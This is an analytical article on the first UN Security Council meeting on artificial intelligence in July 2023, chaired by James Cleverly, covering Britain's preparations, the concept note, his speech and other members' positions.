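# James Cleverly and the first UN Security Council debate on AI risks

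## How Britain brought AI to the Security Council, March to July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary from September 2022 to November 2023, chaired it in New York because Britain held the Council's presidency that month. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first. Two outside experts followed him: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cleverly then gave the British view, and the other Council members gave theirs. The Council adopted no resolution or joint statement, and the meeting is remembered mainly for being the first.

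The debate was also part of a wider British campaign. Six weeks earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November.

### The Council, its presidency and the word "first"

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, explains that the UN Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and that every UN member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

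The members take turns as president, one month each, in English alphabetical order. The president chairs the meetings that the Council has to hold and can also propose events of its own, which diplomats call "signature events". According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020), these events have drawn attention to neglected threats, but some members regard long thematic debates as a distraction from the Council's core work, and critics have complained that presidents choose topics for domestic political reasons. That complaint partly applies to the AI meeting, since Britain was seeking a leading role in regulating AI worldwide, as Reuters' *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* (2023) noted the day before.

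A Security Council president who wants to argue a national position has to step out of that role for the length of the speech. Diplomats call this speaking in a national capacity. Cleverly did so on 18 July. In the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he announces that he will speak as the representative of the United Kingdom, then resumes his functions as President after his speech.

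A formal meeting has a number (this was the 9381st), an agenda that the members adopt at the start, and an official transcript. Britain put AI under a very broad agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", and chose the briefing format, though Guterres and several delegates called the meeting a debate. A Council president cannot impose a formal meeting on the members. In March 2018 they voted down a formal briefing on human rights in Syria, and those who wanted to hear it moved at once to an informal format, the Arria-formula meeting.

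Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, invented that format in March 1992. A priest wanted to tell Council members about the violence he had seen in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Arria could find no formal way for him to speak, so he invited the members to meet him in the delegates' lounge. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020), any member can convene such a gathering, not all members need to attend, and there is usually no record or outcome. By the UN's definition, it is not a formal meeting of the Council. Members have often used the format to try out a subject before a formal debate.

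Two years before Cleverly's meeting, on 17 May 2021, China organised a virtual Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies while it held the Council presidency. Mexico and Kenya, also Council members at the time, co-organised it, and the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and South Africa supported it. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021) reported beforehand that the organisers had named four categories of technology: AI, digital technology, biotechnology and material technology. In *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, published the following week, Megan Roberts described a split over who should write the rules. Some governments wanted to leave the matter to states, while others wanted to involve companies, researchers and civil society. Russia did not attend, and the meeting produced no agreed text.

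The July 2023 debate was the first formal Security Council meeting "focused exclusively on AI", as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast of 2 July, described it. Cleverly went further and told the chamber that it was "the first-ever discussion" of AI in the Council. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, told the same meeting that China's 2021 event had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention "for the first time". Both men had a case, because China's event was an Arria-formula meeting, which gathers the Council's members but is not a meeting of the Council. Cleverly's wording was still too broad, because speakers had already raised AI in some of the Council's earlier discussions of related subjects, which included cybersecurity (June 2021), technology in peacekeeping (August 2021) and technology and security (May 2022).

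### The British run-up

On 22 March 2023, four months before the debate, Cleverly and Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament a government policy that covered AI, *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023). Its four principles are that technology should be open (supporting personal freedom and democratic values), responsible (consistent with human rights and the rule of law), secure (safe and predictable by design) and resilient (reliable enough for the public to trust). In New York, Cleverly based the British position on the same four words.

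In the strategy's chapter on AI, the government made two commitments that led fairly directly to the Security Council debate. It promised to play a leading role on AI in international bodies, including the UN, and to start "an inclusive international dialogue on the current and future risks presented by AI". Its example of a future risk was "general AI systems", which it expected to bring challenges well beyond those of existing technology. It also spoke of a proactive approach to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

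The plan for an inclusive dialogue at the Security Council was in tension with Cleverly's foreword from the start. He wrote that authoritarian regimes had "an alternative vision of harnessing technology for their own ends", and that Britain and its allies would ensure that "the free world" shaped global standards. But an inclusive dialogue at the Council had to include China and Russia, which can both veto its resolutions.

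A week later, on 29 March, the government published a white paper on regulating AI at home. This had five principles of its own, which are easy to confuse with the four in the technology strategy:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning a clear route for people to dispute a harmful decision.

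In *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the press release for the white paper, the UK government promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". Ministers would leave existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, to apply the principles in their own fields rather than create a single AI regulator. The worries the government mentioned were domestic, such as privacy and unfair decisions on loans and mortgages. Britain therefore had a regulatory model to advertise abroad, but the white paper does little to explain why AI belonged before the Security Council.

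The argument from danger became more prominent in the following weeks. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima. Around the end of the month, dozens of experts warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the experts' warning near the top. The government added in a single sentence further down that the Foreign Secretary would convene the Council's first briefing on AI in July.

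Britain announced the summit and the Security Council meeting on the same day, 41 days before the Council met, so the summit plan predated the debate. The announcement gave the summit the headline. It is less clear which idea officials had first. Council presidents often spend months planning a signature event, so British diplomats in New York may well have been working on theirs before June.

James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the choice of subject on 27 June in an interview for PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. He said Britain would use its presidency to deal with the greatest threats to peace "of today and tomorrow". For today he named the war in Ukraine, and for tomorrow he wanted to "rally international cooperation around future technologies". He hoped for "a serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how countries could work together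 to promote its safe and responsible use. The article was headlined *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, but in the published interview Kariuki proposed no UN oversight of AI. He also limited the claim to be first, saying that this would be the first time the Council discussed AI "formally on its agenda".

Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, presented the July programme to reporters on 3 July. Asked about the risks, she said it was not hard to imagine what might happen if nobody regulated autonomous weapons or if AI controlled nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. She also said that AI could help close the gap between rich and poor countries. An Associated Press report in Newsday called the AI meeting the centrepiece of the presidency, although Cleverly was also to chair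 a session on Ukraine the day before. Woodward had modest aims for the AI meeting. She wanted the 15 members to hear from experts and start to talk, and she expected the "truly global multilateral discussion" to take place at Sunak's summit.

### The concept note

Before a themed meeting, the presidency usually circulates a concept note, a short paper that explains the theme and puts questions to the members. Woodward (2023) sent Britain's note to Guterres in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The UN issued it as document S/2023/528 on 17 July, the day before the meeting.

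The British drafters began with the technology. They wrote that older AI systems each did one job, whereas the models behind products such as ChatGPT could handle a wide range of tasks and produce new text, images and speech. They quoted a Bloomberg estimate that the market for this generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

The paper next listed ways AI might help the UN's own work. AI might improve early warning of conflicts, monitor ceasefires in real time and flag breaches, make mine clearance more accurate, and let mediators consult large numbers of people in their own languages and dialects. It could help to check whether states comply with sanctions and to detect attempts to spread dangerous weapons. Aid agencies could use it to act before a crisis rather than after one. For this the paper cited an existing project, Project Jetson, with which the UN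 refugee agency tries to forecast where people will have to flee. Most of the other uses were possibilities, and the paper described them as such. It also included drug discovery, weather prediction, financial fraud and personalised teaching, on the ground that development contributes to stability.

On the side of risk, the drafters opened with the most extreme case. Many leading experts, they wrote, had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", might "endanger humanity". The note contains no account of how this might happen. It moves straight on to what the drafters called "AI frontier risks", the dangers that come with the newest capabilities, and here the list is more concrete:

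- the use of AI in biology in ways that threaten biosecurity;
- cyberattacks with the help of advanced AI;
- disinformation and its effect on democracy;
- the design of weapons of mass destruction.

The paper covered disinformation in the most detail. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, could help a party to a conflict spread fear, interfere in an election or turn people against UN missions. The paper cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. It also warned that attackers could hijack or shut down poorly secured AI systems.

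The paragraph on armed conflict is less detailed. The drafters expected widespread military use of AI to "change the nature of armed conflict", and saw both risks and opportunities in that. They did not mention autonomous weapons or AI in control of nuclear weapons, the two examples Woodward had given reporters eleven days earlier. This omission is odd in a paper addressed to the Security Council, and the note does not explain it.

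Britain asked the Council to do very little that would need a vote. It suggested that members could champion the use of AI in preventing conflict, give experts from civil society a platform, and affirm the importance of international cooperation and human rights. Only one suggestion, that members might take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions", concerned the Council's legal powers. The Council uses these texts to set the tasks of peace operations and to bind states. Britain proposed no treaty and no new UN body.

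They closed with three questions for the speakers. The first was how members could promote the safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its benefits for sustainable development. The second was how the UN could use AI in its own peace and security work, and what safeguards its peace operations would need. The third, the only one squarely about the Council's main job, was how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would make conflicts and instability worse.

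### The briefers

The list of expert speakers changed in the weeks before the meeting. In its forecast of 2 July, Security Council Report expected Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. They may never have been confirmed, since PassBlue reported at about the same time that Britain had not yet announced its experts. Security Council Report's preview of 17 July, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists Clark and Zeng instead and does not mention the change.

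The new pair still included someone from a leading AI company and a Chinese expert. Anthropic had opened a London office that spring, and its chief executive had welcomed the summit in the government's announcement of 7 June. Zeng also had a British connection. The UK government's press release from the morning of the meeting, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, introduces him as co-director of a China-UK research centre on the ethics and governance of AI.

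In early July, Security Council Report said it expected no outcome, meaning no resolution or agreed statement. On the eve of the meeting, it added that members would probably disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

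## What Cleverly said on 18 July 2023

Cleverly called the meeting to order at 10.05 a.m. as President of the Council. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, he welcomed Guterres, invited Clark and Zeng to take part, referred members to Britain's concept note and gave each speaker the floor in turn. He thanked the speakers without commenting on what they said. He spoke fourth in his national capacity, after Zeng and before the 14 other Council members, starting with Japan.

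Cleverly chaired only the first part of the debate. The cover of the record names two presidents, "Mr. Cleverly/Dame Barbara Woodward", but gives no time for the handover. The Emirati speaker thanked "Mr. President", and Albania's ambassador, the second-to-last speaker, later thanked "Madam President", so Woodward took over between the two speeches. According to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to focus on AI and Russia during UN presidency* (2023), Cleverly's trip also included the session on Ukraine, a UN forum on sustainable development and a climate event with Jamaica, and he was due at a security conference in Colorado the next day.

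### The benefits and the risks

The government's published text of the speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, is about 500 words long. Cleverly began with Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey, two British pioneers of computing, then turned to the possible benefits of AI. He said that great discoveries in medicine might be close and that productivity might rise enormously. AI might help countries to adapt to climate change, fight corruption, transform education and meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty and health. It might also reduce violent conflict, the only benefit on his list that falls squarely within the Council's job. He qualified each of these benefits with "may", but said that the gains to humanity overall "will surely be immense".

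He then gave reasons for holding the discussion in the Security Council, listing five risks in fewer than 100 words. He said AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability", a condition in which rival powers, above all nuclear ones, have little reason to strike first. Software that reads radar and satellite data more accurately might prevent a false alarm. It might also find an enemy's hidden missiles, which would give each side a reason to fire before it lost its own. Cleverly gave no such examples for any of the risks.

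Cleverly also said that AI challenges "our fundamental assumptions about defence and deterrence". Deterrence means convincing an enemy that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, which is easier when both sides can judge each other's strength and have time to think. AI may make it harder to judge strength and leave less time to think. He then raised accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield, or who answers for a death when a machine helped to choose the target or chose it alone. It might be the soldier, the commander or the manufacturer. Cleverly called these moral questions and did not mention the laws of war, which several later speakers took as their starting point.

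The other two risks he named were disinformation (false material spread on purpose) and weapons of mass destruction (chiefly nuclear, biological and chemical weapons). He said AI could help both states and "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, obtain these weapons.

He was more certain about some of these claims than others. He said there could "already be no doubt" that AI was making disinformation faster and more widespread, with "hugely harmful" results for democracy and stability. He also said definitely that AI challenges assumptions about deterrence and poses questions about accountability, though these are weak claims. On strategic stability and weapons of mass destruction, he said only what AI "could" do, and he mentioned possible benefits as well as dangers. AI might make the world more stable, and it might help stop such weapons from spreading.

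Later evidence supports only part of the claim about disinformation. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* lists misinformation among the things people already use AI to make, but its effects are harder to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 and found that, in experiments, AI was often at least as persuasive as people with no special training. In one study with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by about 21 percentage points, against 23 for real covert propaganda. Outside the laboratory, the report described manipulation with AI as "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated influence campaigns found little evidence that people had shared the material widely, and only around 1% of the content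 flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, since people and software both miss many fakes. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Cleverly's certainty, two years earlier, that the harm to democracy was already huge.

The more cautious claim, about weapons, has held up better. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real help mixed. Most early trials found little or no advantage over an internet search, a later one found a substantial advantage, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers and government AI institutes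 now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible possibility. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon. This doesn't prove that AI has brought anyone closer to a working weapon, but "could" was a fair word in 2023 and is better supported now. The claim about states is harder to check because governments often classify the relevant data.

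### Four principles

Cleverly next set out the British "vision", which rested on four "irreducible" principles. They were the four in the technology strategy he had presented to Parliament in March, and they overlap only partly with the five in the white paper on regulating AI in Britain.

| Principle | What Cleverly said it meant for AI | Nearest principle in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Open | AI should support freedom and democracy | None |
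| Responsible | AI should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights | Fairness, which includes obeying equality and data protection law |
| Secure | AI should be safe and predictable by design, and should safeguard property rights, privacy and national security | Safety, security and robustness |
| Resilient | The public should be able to trust AI, and critical systems need protection | Safety, security and robustness, in part |

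The speech has no equivalent of the white paper's demands that organisations explain how their systems reach decisions and that people have a way to dispute harmful ones. Accountability is also missing from Cleverly's four principles, which is awkward because he had just given accountability for lethal decisions as one of the reasons for the meeting.

The UK government wrote the list of five for its own regulators, who could use it to ask, for instance, whether a lender can explain why its software rejected a mortgage application. The list of four came from a strategy that also covered semiconductors, telecoms and quantum technology. It described the technological world Britain wanted, and a regulator could not easily use it to assess a particular AI system.

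Cleverly kept close to the strategy's wording but made some cuts. In the UK government's original, resilience also involved "applying proportionate controls on sensitive technology", which in practice means keeping some of it out of hostile hands. He left that out in front of the Chinese and Russian delegates. He kept the phrase "safe and predictable by design", which is a reasonable requirement for a telephone network but suits AI rather badly. Clark had told the Council a few minutes earlier that people do not understand how AI systems work and that some faults may appear only once a system is in use.

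Near the end of the speech, Cleverly appealed for "global unity on essential principles". His own first principle was that AI should support freedom and democracy, and China and Russia were unlikely to accept what Britain meant by those words.

### From "no borders" to global governance

After listing the risks, Cleverly made the central argument of his speech, that governments had to start shaping the "global governance" of such powerful technologies soon, because "AI knows no borders".

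This argument has some merit. Someone can use a model built in one country to write propaganda aimed at another, and software is easy to copy across borders, so no government can contain the harm with its own rules alone. That is a good reason for governments to cooperate, but it doesn't settle which institution should act or whether its rules should be binding. Air travel crosses borders too, and states set its safety standards through a specialised UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, rather than the Security Council. Cleverly did not try to explain what the Council could do about AI that other bodies could not, so he did not make the case for involving it.

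The premise is also only partly true. AI products cross borders easily, but the data centres and companies behind the most capable models are concentrated in a few countries, whose governments can regulate them at home.

News coverage focused on the call for global governance. Massoud led with it the same day in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. She joined two quotations from different parts of the speech, which made Cleverly seem to say that no country would be untouched by AI "because AI knows no borders". In the speech, he gave the lack of borders as his reason for wanting global governance.

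As to where this governance should happen, he offered a list of what already existed. Britain's approach, he said, built on the work of UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the G20 and the AI for Good summit, a UN event in Geneva. He named four more "important partners":

- the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible use of the technology;
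- the G7's Hiroshima Process, which had begun that year and dealt with generative AI;
- the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation;
- the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs AI for Good.

China and Russia belonged to UNESCO, the G20 and the telecommunication union, but not to the OECD, the G7, the Global Partnership or the Council of Europe. In its press release that morning, the UK government said it had started a G7 discussion of AI principles in 2016 that paved the way for the OECD's 2019 recommendations, and that it was a founding member of the Global Partnership in 2020.

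Cleverly said that companies would "need to work with us" to capture the gains and reduce the risks, but he did not say what would happen if a company refused. He then said that world leaders would meet at a summit planned for the autumn to consider the risks of AI and decide how to reduce them "through coordinated action". He gave the Security Council no task of its own. The extract that the government released beforehand likewise covers the summit and the appeal for unity, but none of the five risks.

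He finished with a line from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, "There is a tide in the affairs of men". In the play, Brutus says this before a battle his side loses, to urge his allies to seize their moment.

### What he left out

The speech is closer to the Council's main business than the concept note that Woodward had sent to Guterres four days earlier. It covers strategic stability, deterrence and accountability for lethal decisions, which are all absent from the note. But Cleverly reduced the note's long passage on how AI might help UN peacekeepers, mediators and aid workers to the hope of less violent conflict. He dropped AI-assisted cyberattacks, although they were among the note's main risks and Guterres had just told the meeting that such attacks were already hitting UN operations. He also dropped the danger that someone might hijack a poorly secured AI system.

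Cleverly also did not answer two of the questions Britain had put to the other members, one about the UN's own use of AI and the other about how the Council could monitor the risks.

Cleverly's largest omission was the most extreme risks, as he did not mention human extinction or the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. The nearest he came was the phrase "risks to humanity", in the sentence about companies, which could mean anything from extinction to ordinary harm on a large scale. This does not necessarily mean that the government dismissed the danger, which appeared in both its technology strategy and the concept note. Ministers may have been keeping the subject for the summit, which the UK government said that morning would consider risks "particularly at the frontier of the technology". If so, they did not explain why the Security Council should hear less about it.

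He also said little about remedies. He proposed no new UN body or binding rules, and did not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Guterres had spoken in favour of a new body and a ban less than an hour earlier. Cleverly was probably not responding to him by omitting them, since officials had written at least part of the speech before the meeting. The omissions fit the modest aims that Woodward had described to reporters at the start of the month.

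## How the other speakers answered, and whether the Council was the right place

Guterres, Clark and Zeng spoke before Cleverly, and each asked for something he did not. The members who spoke after him disagreed about whether the Security Council should be discussing AI at all.

The UN Security Council's verbatim record is the best guide to that disagreement. Many readers will instead know the debate from a UN press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. It summarises each Council member's speech in a paragraph or two, leaving out several of the objections and changing the meaning of others.

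### What the briefers wanted

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body on AI. He named as possible models the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear sites), the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (which assesses climate science). These bodies do very different jobs, and a government that would accept a panel of scientists might refuse inspectors. Guterres did not choose between them, though he wanted the new body to administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which sounds closer to inspection than to advice. He also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace, which is a good reason to doubt that inspection would work. As a first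 step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

He was more specific about weapons. He wanted governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in line with the laws of war. He also asked states to agree that human control of nuclear weapons is essential and should never be given up. Cleverly raised lethal decisions and strategic stability later that morning, but proposed no rule on either.

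Brazil and Ecuador shared Guterres's worry about AI and nuclear weapons. None of the five permanent members, all of which have them, took up his principle in their speeches. This doesn't prove they opposed it, but it was the one proposal they could have largely settled among themselves.

Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". Companies had the computers, the data and the money, so they would probably go on deciding what to build. He saw two dangers in this. People could misuse AI, for instance by using a system that helps biologists to make biological weapons instead, and AI systems were unpredictable, because their developers were in effect building engines without understanding combustion. He suggested that the delegates think of AI as a kind of labour that anyone with money could buy, and that was getting cheaper and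 more capable. He asked why AI should not have to pass rigorous tests before people rely on it, as soldiers and emergency workers do.

Clark said there were then no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Companies therefore knew much more about their products than governments did. He argued that sensible regulation would start with being able to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, and that grand policies would fail without such measurements. Clark explained what governments would need to hold companies, including his own, to account, whereas Cleverly had asked only that companies "work with us".

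His argument is also a useful check on Guterres's plans, since inspectors have to know what they are looking for. But it applies to some rules more than others. For example, states don't need to know how to test a chatbot before agreeing that only a human may order a nuclear strike.

Zeng gave the most alarming briefing. He said that existing AI processes information without really understanding it, so people should not trust it with life-and-death decisions or with negotiations between countries. He also said that AI could cause human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, AI might exploit human weaknesses, and people had not yet found a way to protect themselves. In the long term, nobody had given "super-intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humanity, and finding a solution might take decades.

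Zeng did not explain how exploited weaknesses would lead to extinction, so the near-term claim is hard to assess. Still, he warned the Council directly about a danger that Cleverly left out. Guterres had also mentioned "existential risks", but he attributed the warning to AI developers.

Zeng also proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts could more easily agree on scientific and technical questions, and then help members with their decisions. The Council already had working groups on other subjects, such as children and armed conflict, so this was a fairly ordinary request. It was the only proposal from the briefers that the Council could have carried out by itself. No member took it up in the debate, and none explicitly endorsed the new UN body that Guterres had welcomed.

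### Whether AI belonged in the Security Council

Russia made the last and most direct objection. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said that the choice of the Council's chamber for the debate was "not obvious to us". He complained that Britain's concept note contained "no concrete arguments" for a link between AI and international peace and security, only a list of technological trends that could apply to anything. In his view, experts first had to work out what the threats were and how serious they might be, which would probably take years.

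He added that this work had already begun elsewhere. A group of government experts was discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. A General Assembly working group open to every UN member was dealing with the security of digital technology. Polyanskiy thought it would be counterproductive for the Council to duplicate either group's work.

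Polyanskiy's criticism of the concept note was partly fair. Woodward wrote that the Council "has a role to play" in considering how new technologies bear on its mandate, but did not explain what it could add to the work of other bodies. The survey of peacekeepers she cited was about false information in general and dated from before most people had heard of generative AI. However, the note included concrete ways AI could threaten peace, such as by helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Polyanskiy could have called these speculative, but he was wrong to say that they could apply to anything.

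He then told the Council that he had asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace and security, and read out its answer. According to the answer, AI "can pose certain threats", though it could also do good, and three areas deserved attention:

- cyberattacks, which AI could automate and make more powerful;
- autonomous weapons, which might use force without direct human involvement and make armed conflicts worse;
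- disinformation, which could undermine trust and add to social and political tension.

Polyanskiy concluded that attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that AI agreed with him. He may have been joking, but the chatbot's answer contradicted him. All three items in it support Britain's decision to hold the meeting, and two of them, cyberattacks and disinformation, were already in the concept note he had just dismissed. Still, a chatbot's output is poor evidence for either side, since it largely reflects what people have already written.

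In its press release, the United Nations attributed the warnings about weapons and disinformation to Polyanskiy himself and omitted his criticism of the concept note. Someone who read only the summary would think Russia had come to warn the Council about AI.

The rest of his speech weakened his case further. He accused Western governments and technology companies of using AI to spread false stories, block inconvenient truths and tolerate calls to kill Russians. If he was right, that was surely a reason for the Council to discuss AI. Russia had also recently accepted that dangerous speech was the Council's business. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council for 2023* (2024), members had voted unanimously on 14 June, five weeks earlier, for a resolution recognising that hate speech and extremism can help to start or worsen conflicts, and asking UN peace missions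 to monitor both. Such material seems just as relevant to the Council when software produces it.

Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, had a better argument. He read out an opening paragraph that ChatGPT had written, then remarked on its "conceptual imprecisions". He pointed out that AI, unlike other innovations that matter for security, had developed mostly as a civilian technology, and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most, so it was premature to see AI "primarily" through the lens of peace and security. He warned against "securitizing" the subject, or treating it mainly as a threat, by concentrating the discussion in the Council. He said the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, was the best place for a long-term discussion.

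Danese did not want the Council to ignore AI. He was certain that militaries would use it, was alarmed by reports that it could design new poisons and pathogens, and said the Council should be ready to respond to any incidents.

Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, agreed that the Council should not write the principles alone, because all UN members had an equal stake in how AI developed. He added that it would be difficult to limit AI without a global consensus. Without one, developers could move to countries that had never accepted the rules.

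The UN's summary omits both objections. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI*, a report from the same day, likewise mentions Russia's doubts about the forum but not those of Brazil or Ghana. The omissions made it look as if only Russia had doubts.

On the other side, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American deputy ambassador, argued that the Council already had experience with "dual-use capabilities", which have both civilian and military uses, and with bringing new technology into its own work. He gave no examples, but in Resolution 1540 of 2004 the Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and many of the materials involved also have ordinary industrial uses. Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, mentioned a 2020 resolution that encouraged peacekeepers to use new technology to understand their surroundings.

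The Council can deal with a technology when its members agree on what they want to prevent or encourage. In July 2023 they had no such agreement on AI. Software is also harder to control than chemicals because people can copy it at almost no cost.

Switzerland, Malta and Albania described a more limited role for the Council. The Swiss ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, said the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI and the threats it might pose, but that the General Assembly's work on the legal framework should guide the Council. Vanessa Frazier of Malta spoke of an "anticipatory role", in which the Council would watch developments closely and deal with threats in good time. Ferit Hoxha of Albania saw a role for the Council in standards for responsible state behaviour and in assessing risks. Even China, which often sides with Russia in the Council, suggested the Council could study how AI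 affects conflicts.

The Swiss position seems the most sensible. General rules on AI would affect every country, so a body where every country has a vote should write them. The Council would be more useful when a specific danger arises, such as a cyberattack on a peace mission or a fake video that sets off violence between two states. Brazil could probably have accepted this division of work, because Danese also wanted the Council to be vigilant.

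The countries that wanted monitoring did not say who would do it. Diplomats in New York cannot judge the risks of a new AI system without technical help, and the working group that Zeng had proposed earlier in the debate might have provided some. Monitoring would also achieve little if the danger came from a permanent member, which could veto any resolution against itself. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, were both permanent members.

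### Who should write the rules

The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that the UN should have the "central coordinating role" in developing principles for AI, and that developing countries should take a full part. He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in line with its own "national conditions", so he was not asking for a strong central regulator. He called for systems to warn of risks, tests throughout the life of an AI system, and a guarantee that humans could "press the pause button at critical moments", but did not say who should be able to press it or what would count as critical. On testing, he was close to Clark, who had praised China's new rules on generative AI for including it.

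Zhang then accused "certain developed countries" of forming "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological progress. He named no one, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China since October 2022. Several of the groups that Cleverly had just called partners, including the G7, also excluded China. Zhang had a point about the clubs, since countries outside them have no vote on the principles their members adopt. But that doesn't make the principles bad or mean that a group has to include everyone before it can begin.

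France and Japan supported both the UN and smaller international groups working on AI. Nicolas de Rivière, the French ambassador, praised the Global Partnership on AI and the rules that the European Union and the Council of Europe were preparing, but also called the UN an "irreplaceable framework". Takei Shunsuke, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, promoted the G7's Hiroshima Process but thought the UN could bring more people into the rule-making. He also said that AI should follow democratic values and "should not be a tool for rulers".

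DeLaurentis made a similar point more sharply, saying that no UN member should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Like Zhang, he did not name the countries he meant.

On military AI, DeLaurentis invited all countries to endorse a political declaration that the United States had proposed earlier that year. Under it, states would use military AI in line with international law, keep it accountable to a human chain of command, and take steps to reduce accidents and unintended bias. Because a political declaration is not legally binding, it is quicker to agree than a treaty but can do little about a government that breaks its word. It was also an American text, which was unlikely to appeal to a Chinese government that had just asked for the UN to be at the centre. Zhang asked countries not to use AI to seek "military hegemony" and offered no text for them to sign.

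Ecuador's Pérez Loose said that ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and called for a legally binding international framework on AI. He wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons wherever sufficient human control was impossible. He was the only delegate to mention what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which he described as how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". Malta also supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Gabon wanted the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms.

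The United Arab Emirates was more worried about overregulation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, began by saying that AI was developing faster than governments could follow, which the UAE Mission to the UN (2023) repeated in its press release. He asked for common rules "before it is too late", but also warned that rigid ones could hold back innovation, especially in emerging economies. These positions are compatible, though he gave no example of a rule that would be too rigid. The only specific rules he asked for were mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and false information.

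The United Nations summary misstated Mozambique's position. Manuel Gonçalves, the country's deputy foreign minister, said it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. The summary had him "noting" credible evidence of "a real risk" and calling for an agreement as a result, as if the evidence had already emerged.

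Gonçalves's condition would be difficult to apply. He did not say who would judge the evidence, and proof that AI could destroy humanity might arrive too late for a treaty, which usually takes years to negotiate. Sharaf, who spoke next, urged the Council not to "wait for the moment of crisis". But few governments would accept strict limits on a valuable technology without some evidence that they were necessary. A treaty requiring states to collect and share such evidence could have been a compromise, but nobody suggested one.

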